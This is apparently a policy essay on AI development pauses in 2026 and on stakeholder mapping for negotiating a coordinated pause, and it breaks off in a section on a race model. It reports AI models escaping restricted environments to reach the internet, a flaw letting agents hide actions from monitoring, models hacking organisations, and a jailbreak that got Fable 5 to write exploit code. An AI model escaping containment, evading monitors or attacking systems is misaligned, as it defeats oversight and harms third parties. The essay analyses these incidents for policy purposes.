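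In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had promised to pause training for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on public statements, would have resumed 22 days later than it needed to.

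The pause seems to have been useful. OpenAI tasked teams of AI agents with breaking out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed those flaws before it resumed, but it judged for itself whether the fixes were good enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

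OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI's researchers had voiced safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. The researchers may have helped stop the release, though OpenAI's managers made the decision. Shelving a model keeps it from the public but doesn't stop the company from studying it or training the next one.

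### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its later delays

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026, in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its participation threshold had been zero, because the original promise applied whatever other developers did, but its decision to pause now depends partly on its rivals' position. The change is unusually clear evidence of race dynamics because Anthropic rewrote a written commitment with its competitors in mind.

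Anthropic has since paused some work without being required to. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings where a model practises tasks) for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations. According to KTVU, staff discovered this by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs.

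The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November comes earlier in a model's development, at pretraining. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if safety and security work hasn't progressed enough. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic moved technical staff to safety work and is building computing systems that make its models harder to steal. It has also suspended the general release of new frontier models for an unspecified period.

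OpenAI responded the same day with an essay by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how smart AI systems may become, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Both proposals are for the whole industry, and neither commits OpenAI to delaying its next model while Anthropic waits.

Amodei calls a full pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This promise is weaker than the one Anthropic removed in February because it depends on what the company's leaders believe, whereas the old policy tied a pause to levels of capability and safeguards that Anthropic had described in advance.

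### Why the companies' explanations are weak evidence

Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the November delay. He may well be right, but a company has reasons to describe any delay as responsible. Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market 11 days earlier, and Amodei announced the delay in an essay in which he also asked for new laws. A developer could give the same explanation if its data centre wasn't ready or its training data needed more work.

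A costly delay is better evidence of a company's motives than a statement, because a company that cared only about winning would avoid the cost. Scripps News reports that Amodei called the setbacks "costly delays", and UNN describes investor pressure to release models quickly. But outsiders can't easily measure the cost, since Anthropic could reassign the chips it had reserved for pretraining.

Embedded evaluators could check much of this. They could look up when the company had planned to start training before it announced a delay, and see how it used its chips during the delay. They could also find out who had to approve a restart, and whether that person ever refused.

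OpenAI's August and September pauses and Anthropic's August halt all followed break-ins or escapes. They show that a developer will stop some work for a few days or weeks after its own systems have misbehaved. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would stop because of a test result known only inside the company, as a coordinated pause would require. The November delay is the best candidate for a pause without an incident, and the evidence for that is Amodei's own account.

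### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without permission. The order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government therefore cut off access worldwide with an order that applied only to foreign nationals.

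The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and said the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later reported that much weaker models could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has the most to gain from this claim, but anyone with the Amazon report could test it.

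Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that officials had also asked Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that he had resisted. The case is more useful to a planner than the developers' own pauses because the government stopped a company that wanted to continue.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. According to Bove, the market went back to where it had been before the order. The lasting change is closer government involvement before a release.

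The order also affected a rival, OpenAI, which at first limited its new GPT-5.6 models to selected partners at the government's request (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). OpenAI complied but said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default" (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026). Companies are probably more likely to comply with an official request when the government has just switched off a competitor's product.

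The government may not be able to do this again. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls of its kind, and Ghaffary and Eastland say it raised legal questions about whether such controls can regulate access to a model. Anthropic complied and negotiated, but a company that resisted might win in court. The order also didn't require Anthropic to stop training any models, though losing access to the company's best model may have slowed its foreign researchers.

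### Chip controls and the Texas grid pause

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. These controls have lasted far longer than any other case here, but they have changed several times. Nvidia designed weaker chips to fit the rules, and the government then tightened the rules to cover them. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for one such chip, the H20, and that summer it allowed sales again. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip.

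Shipments did not recover much after those decisions. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and in February 2026 it said it had not yet earned any revenue from H200s for China. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying American chips, so part of the shortage was China's own choice. A planner who attributed the whole shortage to US export controls would overestimate the effect such controls can have on a country that still wants the chips.

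US export controls on advanced chips have probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not a lack of money. Chinese companies own only a small share of the world's AI computing power, yet their best models have usually trailed the best American models by less than a year. Nobody knows how close they would have come without the controls. The controls have also given Chinese customers a strong reason to support Huawei.

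American governments intended the controls to keep China behind, and left American developers free to buy as many chips as they could afford. The controls are therefore good evidence that a state can limit a rival's chip supply for years, but poor evidence that a state would limit its own companies.

In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. By late 2025 large new customers had requested more than 200 gigawatts from the state's grid operator, mostly for data centres, while the state's record demand was about 86 gigawatts. Many of those projects would never have been built, so the pause has delayed less computing power than the number of stalled requests suggests.

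A pause on approvals also lets sites that are already connected keep running. OpenAI can keep training at its existing campus in Abilene, for example. The pause would affect a developer later, when it needed power for another building, and by then it might have found a site in another state or installed its own gas turbines. The Texas pause could slow frontier AI development if it lasted for years and other states copied it.

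### The cases compared

| Case (2026 unless stated) | Who decided | Pressure | What stopped | How long | Rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February | Anthropic | Competition | No work; a promise ended | Still dropped | Already free to continue |
| Fable 5 suspension, June | Commerce Department; Anthropic extended it to all users | Amazon's report | Access to two models | 19 days for Fable 5 | OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to selected partners |
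| OpenAI's first training pause, announced in August | OpenAI | Hugging Face attack; signs of Astra's hacking ability | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | No joint pause; Anthropic separately halted some work |
| Anthropic's halt, announced in August | Anthropic | Probably its models' break-ins during tests | External cyber evaluations; riskier training environments | Several weeks | No joint pause; OpenAI separately halted some work |
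| OpenAI's second training pause, September | OpenAI | A model's unauthorised internet access | Training and internal inference of its most capable models | 11 days | No known matching pause |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | OpenAI | Its researchers' concerns | A public release | October date dropped | No known matching delay |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | Anthropic | None, according to Amodei | The start of its next model | At least six weeks | Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November |
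| Chip controls on China, from 2022 | US government | National security | Sales of advanced chips | Four years, with exceptions | American developers kept buying |
| Texas grid pause, August | Texas authorities | Probably demand for power | Grid approvals for data centres | Not confirmed | Sites in other states unaffected |

### Stopping one project and slowing the whole field

Most of these decisions stopped part of one company's work. Whether they also slowed the frontier depends on how close the nearest rival was. Suppose the leading developer would reach some dangerous capability on 1 June and its closest rival on 1 July. If only the leader pauses, whether for six weeks or six months, the rival gets there first on 1 July, and the capability arrives one month later than it would have. If only the rival pauses, the capability still arrives on 1 June.

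A developer that pauses alone delays the frontier by the length of its pause or by its lead over the closest rival, whichever is shorter. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September delayed it by at most 11 days, and not at all if another company was ahead. The leading American developers are at most a few months apart, so even a year's pause by one of them would probably delay the frontier by only those few months.

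This calculation assumes that the rival doesn't depend on the leader, but some followers learn from the leaders' models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would therefore slow Chinese ones too. If followers depend that much on the leaders, a pause by all the American developers could gain more time than their lead over China suggests. A pause by one American company would gain much less, because Chinese developers could keep copying the others.

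Measurements of AI progress show no sign that the summer's pauses slowed the field. METR found a speed-up at Anthropic over a period that included the company's August halt, but the estimate is far too uncertain to reveal the loss of a few weeks. The November delay may be easier to detect because it postpones a whole model, but probably not until well into 2027.

An action that affected every developer at once would delay the frontier by closer to the action's full length. A legal waiting period or a halt at TSMC could do this, but neither has happened. The standard behind the Fable 5 order came closest, since Anthropic argued that applying it across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Even that would have stopped only releases, not training.

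### What each view can claim

**The leading developers** made every decision in the table that stopped frontier training, so the view that they can slow AI development has the most supporting cases. Anthropic's dropped pledge counts against this view because it suggests that competition limits what a company will promise. A stronger counterexample would be a developer that announced a long pause and then resumed early because a rival had kept going.

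**Governments.** The Commerce Department is the only actor in the table that stopped a frontier developer from doing something it wanted to do. Governments also imposed the longest restriction, the chip controls, but none has yet stopped a frontier training run. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing, so governments' ability to slow AI development may be tested in 2027. If Congress passed a mandatory waiting period and developers avoided it by moving their research abroad, the view that governments can slow development would be much less convincing.

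Of the actors in these cases, **suppliers** have shown the least ability to slow AI development. Nvidia withheld chips from China because the US government told it to, and kept designing products that it could still sell there. Amazon, which rents computers to Anthropic and owns part of it, set off the Fable 5 suspension by reporting a weakness, not by cutting off computing power. If a serious shortage of power or chips lasted for two years and frontier models kept improving at the same rate, that would seriously weaken the view that suppliers can slow development by restricting supply.

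The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that individuals and expert communities can slow AI development, if the researchers' concerns really changed the decision. The employees' letter came before the later pauses, but so did the break-ins, which explain the pauses better. If many senior researchers publicly opposed a release, the company went ahead, and few of them left, that would suggest that researchers' opinions matter only when managers already share them.

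**People affected by AGI.** No union, user group or country without a frontier developer made any of these decisions. Hugging Face, an outsider harmed by the July intrusion, did affect one of them by detecting the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. If a few companies or governments kept a pause going for years without consulting anyone else, the practical argument for including affected people would weaken, but the moral argument would not.

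## How a map is used to plan a negotiation

Most of the delays of 2026 were decisions that one company or government could make alone. Delaying all frontier AI development would require several rivals to act together, so a planner needs the map to decide whom to include, who could check compliance, and whom to approach first.

### From the agreement to the parties

The planner first specifies the agreement, because whose consent matters depends on the terms. These need to be more specific than "a slowdown in AI", such as a promise that developers will start no training run above a stated size for six months, with outside evaluators checking. The planner can then go through the map and check, for each party, whether the promise would still work if that party refused.

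In *3-d Negotiation*, Lax and Sebenius (2006) advise business negotiators to start preparing by thinking hard about the interested parties. They note that even buying a car can involve more than the buyer and the dealer, because the buyer's bank may have to approve a loan and the dealer may have to ask a manager about the discount. An all-party map shows everyone who is or could be involved in a deal, along with each party's interests and what it would do without a deal. For a pause by AI developers, the map would include the chief executives who would sign, the directors who would approve it, the engineers who would stop work and the investors who might object.

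The map may show that the planner is talking to the wrong person, such as a laboratory head whose parent company can overrule her. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Have you chosen the right counterpart?* recommends checking for this when someone refuses to meet.

A map that shows only the leaders in a negotiation can make a deal look nearly finished when it still needs the consent of many others. *Tommy Koh and the U.S.-Singapore Free Trade Agreement* (Green and Sebenius, 2014) recounts how Singapore's prime minister, Goh Chok Tong, proposed a trade deal to President Clinton during a midnight round of golf in November 2000. Clinton agreed and thought two months would be enough. The announcement surprised his own secretary of state. Singapore's chief negotiator, Tommy Koh, knew that American trade officials need the formal or informal consent of many others, that some in Congress resented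 the lack of consultation, and that a new president was about to take office. The two countries did not sign until May 2003.

Green and Sebenius treat such an effort as a campaign of many smaller negotiations. The planner sorts the parties into a few "fronts" and decides whether to work on them one after another or all at once. For a pause, the fronts might be the developers, the cloud providers, the competition authorities and the White House. Progress on one front can make progress on another possible, since developers may not talk seriously until the competition authorities give them permission. Green and Sebenius applied this idea to the Singapore deal afterwards, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't show that negotiators who use it do better.

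### Spoilers

*Strategic Negotiation Preparation Worksheet* (Wilkinson, 2024), a form written at Harvard, asks negotiators to note who might need to sign off on a deal and who could act as a "spoiler". These can be different people. For example, a small open-weight developer could ruin a pause by releasing a model that lets everyone else catch up, even though its signature might add little to the agreement.

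In a 1997 article, the American political scientist Stephen Stedman sorted the spoilers of peace agreements in civil wars by what they want, and his three types carry over fairly well to AI. A limited spoiler objects to something specific, such as inspectors seeing a model's design, and a redrafted clause may satisfy it. A greedy spoiler asks for more whenever it risks little by asking, so concessions alone won't satisfy it and it also needs to face a penalty for refusing. A total spoiler won't accept any version of the agreement. An example would be a developer whose leaders think all slowdowns are wrong and expect to win the race. The only options with a total spoiler are to make the agreement work without it or to have a government compel it.

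A party's type is hard to judge from outside. A greedy party has an incentive to pose as a total spoiler if that brings it a better offer, and a planner who believes it may give up on a party that could have joined.

### Verifiers

A verifier checks whether the parties are doing what they promised. It needs access to the right evidence, enough skill to interpret it, and the trust of every party that relies on its reports. Few organisations have all three for any agreement that includes China. METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it an obvious candidate for a pause among American developers. But a Chinese developer would have little reason to trust it, and American developers would probably distrust a Chinese evaluator just as much. Joint teams from both countries or an institute from a third country might solve this.

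Cloud providers can see how many chips a customer is using more easily than what the customer is using them for. They could therefore catch a large secret training run but might miss a smaller one hidden among ordinary work. Some also own shares in the developers they would be checking.

Verifiers also have to agree to do the job, and they have limited staff. METR has six people at Anthropic. At that ratio, a pause by five developers would need 30 people, so a planner should ask METR whether it could supply them before promising inspections. If it can't, the agreement may need fewer parties, less thorough checks or a few months' delay while evaluators hire.

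### Interests, alternatives and thresholds

For each party whose consent the agreement needs, the planner records what that party wants, its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), and its participation threshold. A party should accept only a deal that is better than its BATNA.

A developer's alternative to joining a pause can improve as more rivals join. Suppose developer E would earn an extra $2 billion by carrying on while four rivals paused, and values the added safety from its own participation at $1 billion. E will then stay out however many others join, so approaching the developers in a different order won't bring it in. The planner has to make staying out less profitable. If a government limited how much extra computing power cloud providers could rent to developers outside the pause, E's gain from staying out might fall to $500 million, and joining would become the better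 choice.

A threshold depends on the agreement as well as the party. Anthropic's delay to its next model suggests that it is willing to pause alone for several weeks, but it might not be willing to do so for six months.

The map should also record the people behind each negotiator, since in two-level games they can block a deal that both negotiators want. Sebenius (2012) argues in *Level II Negotiations* that each side can help the other deal with its internal opponents. For example, in the 1990s Stuart Eizenstat negotiated for the United States over compensation for Nazi slave labour. His German counterpart, Otto Lambsdorff, was struggling to get German companies to pay enough, so he suggested that Eizenstat have President Clinton write to the German chancellor. Eizenstat said the letter helped bring in a lot of money.

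William Ury, a negotiation scholar whom Sebenius cites, advises sketching the speech in which the other side's leader would defend the deal at home. A planner could draft that speech for the chief executive of an AI company that has just listed its shares. She would have to tell shareholders why a six-month pause was in their interest. "Our four closest rivals have stopped too" is a much better line for her than "we thought it was right". If the planner can't write her a believable speech, the deal probably isn't ready to offer.

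### Evidence of where a party stands

Public statements are the easiest evidence of a party's position to find, but they are often meant for a different audience from the person making the map. At an international summit in 1978, the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt posed as reluctant to stimulate his country's economy. According to research that Sebenius cites, he privately favoured the policy and let other countries appear to push him into it. A prominent labour negotiator told Sebenius about a union and an employer who knew from the start what terms they would reach. They stayed shut in a room until the early hours, occasionally shouting and banging the table, so that union members would believe the deal had been hard won. Anyone who mapped their positions from this display would have wrongly recorded them as far apart.

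Announcements about AI rules can mislead in the same way. In 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code to help developers of general-purpose models comply with its AI Act. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* points out that Meta said in February that it wouldn't sign, months before the text was final. Meta can't have been judging the finished code, and the article argues that developers could use the threat of not signing to get the text diluted. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that the Act still binds developers who don't sign, and that they can show compliance in some other way. A planner would therefore be wrong to record Meta's announcement as a judgement of the final code or as a refusal to follow the law.

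Better evidence usually costs the party something if it turns out to be false.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes | Support for or opposition to an exact text | A party may vote against a whole text because of one clause, or trade its vote for something else |
| Filings | Detailed objections, sometimes with proposed wording | A company may ask for more than it needs, expecting to compromise |
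| Signed statements | Who will support a position in public | The wording may be vague enough for people who disagree |
| Staff surveys | Views that employees won't express under their own names | Those who reply may differ from those who don't |

Filings are especially useful when a text goes through several drafts. Participants in the EU code had until 15 January 2025 to comment on its second draft, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. A planner could compare a company's comments on successive drafts to see which objections it repeated, since those are more likely to be real limits than the ones it dropped.

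Anyone using a staff survey needs to check how many people answered. Suppose 200 of a developer's 1,000 employees reply and 160 of them support a pause. That is 80 per cent of the replies, but support among all employees could be anywhere from 16 per cent, if everyone who didn't reply opposes a pause, to 96 per cent, if they all support one.

Private conversations can correct the public record, though people may bluff in them too. Eizenstat had known Lambsdorff for about 25 years, so each could tell the other his real limits. Few people in the American and Chinese AI industries have known one another that long. Sebenius also cites a study of international bargaining in which leaders seldom tried to assess the other side's internal politics, and usually did it badly when they tried. The planner should therefore check any uncertain position the plan depends on.

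### Planning backward from the hardest party

Negotiators often sign up their closest allies first. In 1990 the United States was building a coalition against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and Israel looked like its strongest regional ally. But Israel's formal membership might have kept many Arab states out, so the Americans left it out of the coalition and started elsewhere. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers*, which tells this story, sets out Sebenius's alternative, backward mapping:

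1. Map the current and possible parties, with their interests and no-deal options.
2. Estimate how hard each would be to win over and how much its agreement would be worth.
3. Note who influences whom, who defers to whom and who owes whom a favour.
4. Take the party that is hardest to persuade among those the deal needs, and ask which earlier agreements with others would make it most likely to say yes.
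5. Ask the same about the hardest of those others, and continue until the chain reaches someone who will talk now.

A pause that needs Chinese developers to join could face a problem like the one with Israel. An evaluator with close ties to the American military might be keen to support the pause, but naming it the official inspector could keep the Chinese developers out.

### Five developers and a six-month pause

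Suppose five developers are considering a six-month pause. Each will join once a certain number of others have done so.

| Developer | Others that must already have joined |
| --- | --- |
| A | 0 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 2 |
| D | 4 |
| E | 3 |

D is the hardest to persuade because it will join only after all the others. The planner works backward from D and finds that the order must be A, B, C, E, D. All five join when the planner approaches them in that order.

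If the planner had approached the organisations in alphabetical order, D would have refused because only three others had joined. E would then have joined, bringing the number to four, and the planner could have gone back to D. At best, the planner would have wasted one meeting. But D might also have refused in public, told its investors that it wouldn't pause, and started a training run that it was then reluctant to interrupt.

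Suppose the planner has misjudged A, which will join only if one other developer does. Nobody will go first, so this increase of one in A's threshold cuts the number of members from five to none. Yet all five would be content with a pause that included everyone, since none requires more than four partners. The American sociologist Mark Granovetter described the same effect in 1978. In his example, 100 people in a crowd have thresholds from 0 to 99, and all of them riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person riots.

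Simultaneous signing solves A's problem. Each developer signs a text that takes effect only when enough others have signed. The planner doesn't need all five to sign at once, because A and B each meet the other's condition for signing. Once those two have signed together, C, E and D can follow in turn.

A neutral party, such as a law firm, could also collect everyone's conditions in confidence. It would start with all the developers that had signed, remove any whose conditions weren't met, and repeat until no more had to be removed. This finds the largest group in which everyone's conditions are met, whereas approaching developers one at a time can stop at a smaller group. With A's threshold at 1, starting with all the signatories gives five members, while approaching them one at a time gives none. The signatures should lapse if too few arrive by a set date, so that nobody stays bound to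 a failed plan. The promises would still need clearance under competition law.

An agreement can name the parties that must ratify it before it takes effect. This protects each of them from being bound while another is not, but it also gives each of them a veto. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named countries, and it is still not in force because several of them have never ratified it, although most of the world has joined. Requiring a certain number of parties, without naming them, avoids the veto, but the agreement can then take effect without the party that matters most.

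The last mistake is leaving a party off the map. Suppose A's threshold is 0 again, but D will join only if a sixth developer, F, joins too. The planner has never heard of F. A, B, C and E join in order, but D then refuses, and the agreement stops at four members. Having the original five sign simultaneously wouldn't help, because D would still require F to join.

If F needs four others, it can join at once and D will follow, making six members. If F needs five, F and D are waiting for each other and have to sign together. The planner could have discovered F by asking D whose absence would make it refuse, as well as how many partners it wanted. F might not be a developer. For example, D could be waiting for a government to promise that it won't prosecute the members for colluding.

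### Where the example is too simple

Real rivals also negotiate with each other between the planner's visits. Saadia Touval, a scholar of international mediation, argued that a sequence of two-party talks can't adequately describe multilateral negotiations. D might persuade C to raise its threshold, or E and D might agree to hold out together for better terms. The planner should ask each party again before the final signing, because their thresholds may have changed since the first round.

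The example also leaves out bargaining over terms. *Sequencing bilateral negotiations with externalities* presents a formal model in which one party negotiates in turn with two others, and each deal affects the outcome of the other. If the two differ only in bargaining power, the combined gains are larger when the talks start with the stronger one. This is consistent with putting D last, because D's position depends on its waiting for others, not on its bargaining power. But if two developers were equally willing to start, the model would be a reason to begin with the stronger bargainer. The model describes stylised deals between two parties at a time, so it deserves less weight than good information about who is waiting for whom.

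### How the map changes with the goal

The map, like the power–interest grid, has to be redrawn for each agreement because the necessary parties, spoilers and verifiers all change. The entries below are inferences from current actors' positions and powers.

| Agreement | Whose consent it needs | Who could spoil it | Who could verify it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting serious AI incidents between the US and China | Both governments, including the offices that would run the channel | A developer that hides an incident; an intelligence agency that exploits the reports | Victims and security researchers who detect intrusions themselves |
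| Shared safety tests | The three leading developers and whoever designs the tests | A developer that trains its model to pass the tests without making it safer | Outside evaluators; government AI institutes |
| A six-month joint pause | Every developer within about six months of the frontier; competition authorities | A follower that keeps training; a newcomer that rents spare chips | Embedded evaluators; cloud providers |
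| A treaty limiting training | The US, China and countries that might host evasive developers; two-thirds of the US senators voting | A later government that withdraws; a secret state project | International inspectors with access to chip makers' sales records |

Shared tests are probably the easiest of the four to start, since they cost little and even two developers would learn something by comparing results. A follower that refused to join the tests would do the others little harm, but its refusal to join a pause could end the pause. Meta and SpaceXAI are therefore optional for the tests and probably necessary for the pause.

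Incident reporting needs almost no consent from developers if governments can compel them to report. It depends much more on officials whom a planner working on a pause might never meet, such as the people who would answer the hotline at night. Cloud providers hardly matter to incident reporting, but they would be among the main verifiers of a pause.

An easier agreement can make a harder one possible. Under the coordinated pausing proposal, for example, developers must all accept a test before failing it can stop anyone's work. However, a planner should not assume that a developer will want the same number of partners for both agreements. A developer that joined the tests with two partners may want five before it pauses.

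### What the Intelligence Rising games found

Planners can rehearse an agreement by having people play the parties. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about a race to build "radically transformative AI" (roughly AGI). The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and totalled almost 200 hours. Players usually formed four teams, representing the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chose two policy actions and how to divide its AI research, without knowing the other teams' choices. Teams could also keep some moves secret.

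Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and parties often broke those agreements. After a treaty, the facilitator could privately ask each team whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was harder if the teams had put more work into verification, but usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated anyway. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe one kind of move in which a company signs a treaty against advancing the frontier before safety research is complete, then keeps advancing it in secret.

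Teams in the games often left negotiations until someone was about to finish the race, and these hurried talks usually failed to satisfy both governments. Some late agreements collapsed into cyberattacks or military conflict within minutes. The games went better when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and added strict checks. Pausing before anyone had reached AGI also often prevented catastrophe. But no team that was ready to deploy its most advanced system chose to wait because of safety concerns, although the facilitator nearly always offered that choice.

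Players in the games rarely prioritised audits of the companies, even though deception was common. They also rightly saw the runner-up as dangerous, since in quite a few games it attacked the leader to stop it from winning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that governments need a promise that whoever wins will leave the others their independence. On a map, this promise would go in the column for what each party wants in return. A planner thinking only about training runs and inspections could easily leave it out.

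These findings are weak evidence about how often real agreements would fail. The facilitators acknowledge that they helped design the game, judged the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules also favoured some results, because companies raced ahead and created problems unless governments acted early. Players who cheated also faced none of the lawsuits, resignations and retaliation that a chief executive could face for breaking a real agreement.

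The players were also unrepresentative. Most of the in-person games took place in Britain, and most players came from Europe or North America, so the Chinese government's actions in the games usually reflected how a few Westerners imagined it would behave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that China's players tended to take safety seriously and keep to a consistent policy, and that electing a Republican to succeed a Democratic president usually disrupted agreements. Both patterns may reflect the players' politics more than how either country behaves, particularly since even American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

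A four-team game also can't reveal a missing developer like F unless a player happens to invent it. The designers tried adding other actors in early versions and found that those without advanced AI research or the power to govern it had little to do and seldom changed the outcome. Such actors may have little influence in the real world too, but the result may also come from rules that gave them few moves. The usual teams did not include a chip supplier such as ASML.

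Games are more useful for testing a particular plan. A planner could give six people the roles of A to F, with private instructions about their thresholds and alternatives, and let them negotiate for a day. If the player representing D kept asking about a company that wasn't on the map, the planner would learn with little effort that the map might be incomplete.

### Whether AI negotiators have used such maps

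There is no known record of participants in an AI negotiation using a formal stakeholder map. The EU code is the kind of case where one might have appeared, since its drafting took nearly a year and involved many kinds of organisation. Another is the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, which took about two years to negotiate and opened for signature in September 2024. GPPi, a think tank in Berlin, analysed those talks to learn where different actors stood on regulating AI, but its analysis came out after the treaty had opened for signature.

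The *EU AI Act Stakeholder Map* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, shows the bodies that the Act involves, with their composition and responsibilities. A company could use it to find out which authority to deal with. The map was made to explain how the EU governs AI under a law it had already passed. A negotiator would still have to add what each body wants, what it would accept and whom it is waiting for.

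Such a map may exist even though there is no record of one. Delegations prepare in private, and few would want the other side to read their estimate of the lowest offer it would accept.

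## Whether a map should be public

Most of a map is less sensitive than an estimate of a rival's lowest acceptable offer. One benefit of publishing it is that the people on it, who are usually the first to notice mistakes, can correct it. A company can point out that a director left in March, and a developer the mapmakers hadn't heard of can ask why it is missing. But few corrections arrive unprompted. Only one of the 39 projects new to the 2020 survey came from a reader's suggestion, so a publisher has to ask for corrections and act on them.

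Publication also helps outsiders hold actors to their promises. Critics could show that OpenAI's embedded assessments fell short of Altman's pledge because the pledge and some of the terms were public. A public map that listed each developer's promises beside its conduct would let journalists and legislators make such comparisons quickly.

A public map can also create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose two developers would each pause if the other did, and a planner confidentially sends both a map that shows this. Each learns that the other is willing, but can't be sure the other has seen the same information, so both may put off pausing. If the planner publishes the map, each also knows that the other has this information.

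### The race model

The best-known theoretical argument against publication comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They modelled a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, with these rules:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random from 0 to a maximum of *μ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
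- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

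The maximum capability, *μ*, shows how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *μ* is 0.1, even the weakest team can make up for its lack of skill by giving up a tenth of its safety. If *μ* is 10, cutting corners seldom changes who wins. Armstrong and colleagues assume the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can do one of two things:

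- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and that success is worth 1 − *e* to the runner-up, so losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*.
- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its own success is worth 1, so winning is worth almost *s* − Δ.

The runner-up will hold back if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

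With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 0.6. The runner-up then gets 0.2 from losing (0.5 × 0.4) and can't get more than 0.2 from winning (0.4 − 0.2). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could get almost 0.4 from winning and only 0.3 from losing, so it would lower its own safety to overtake the leader. A lead of 0.5 would let the leader be completely safe, while a lead of 0.05 would allow safety of only 0.1.

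### More teams and more information

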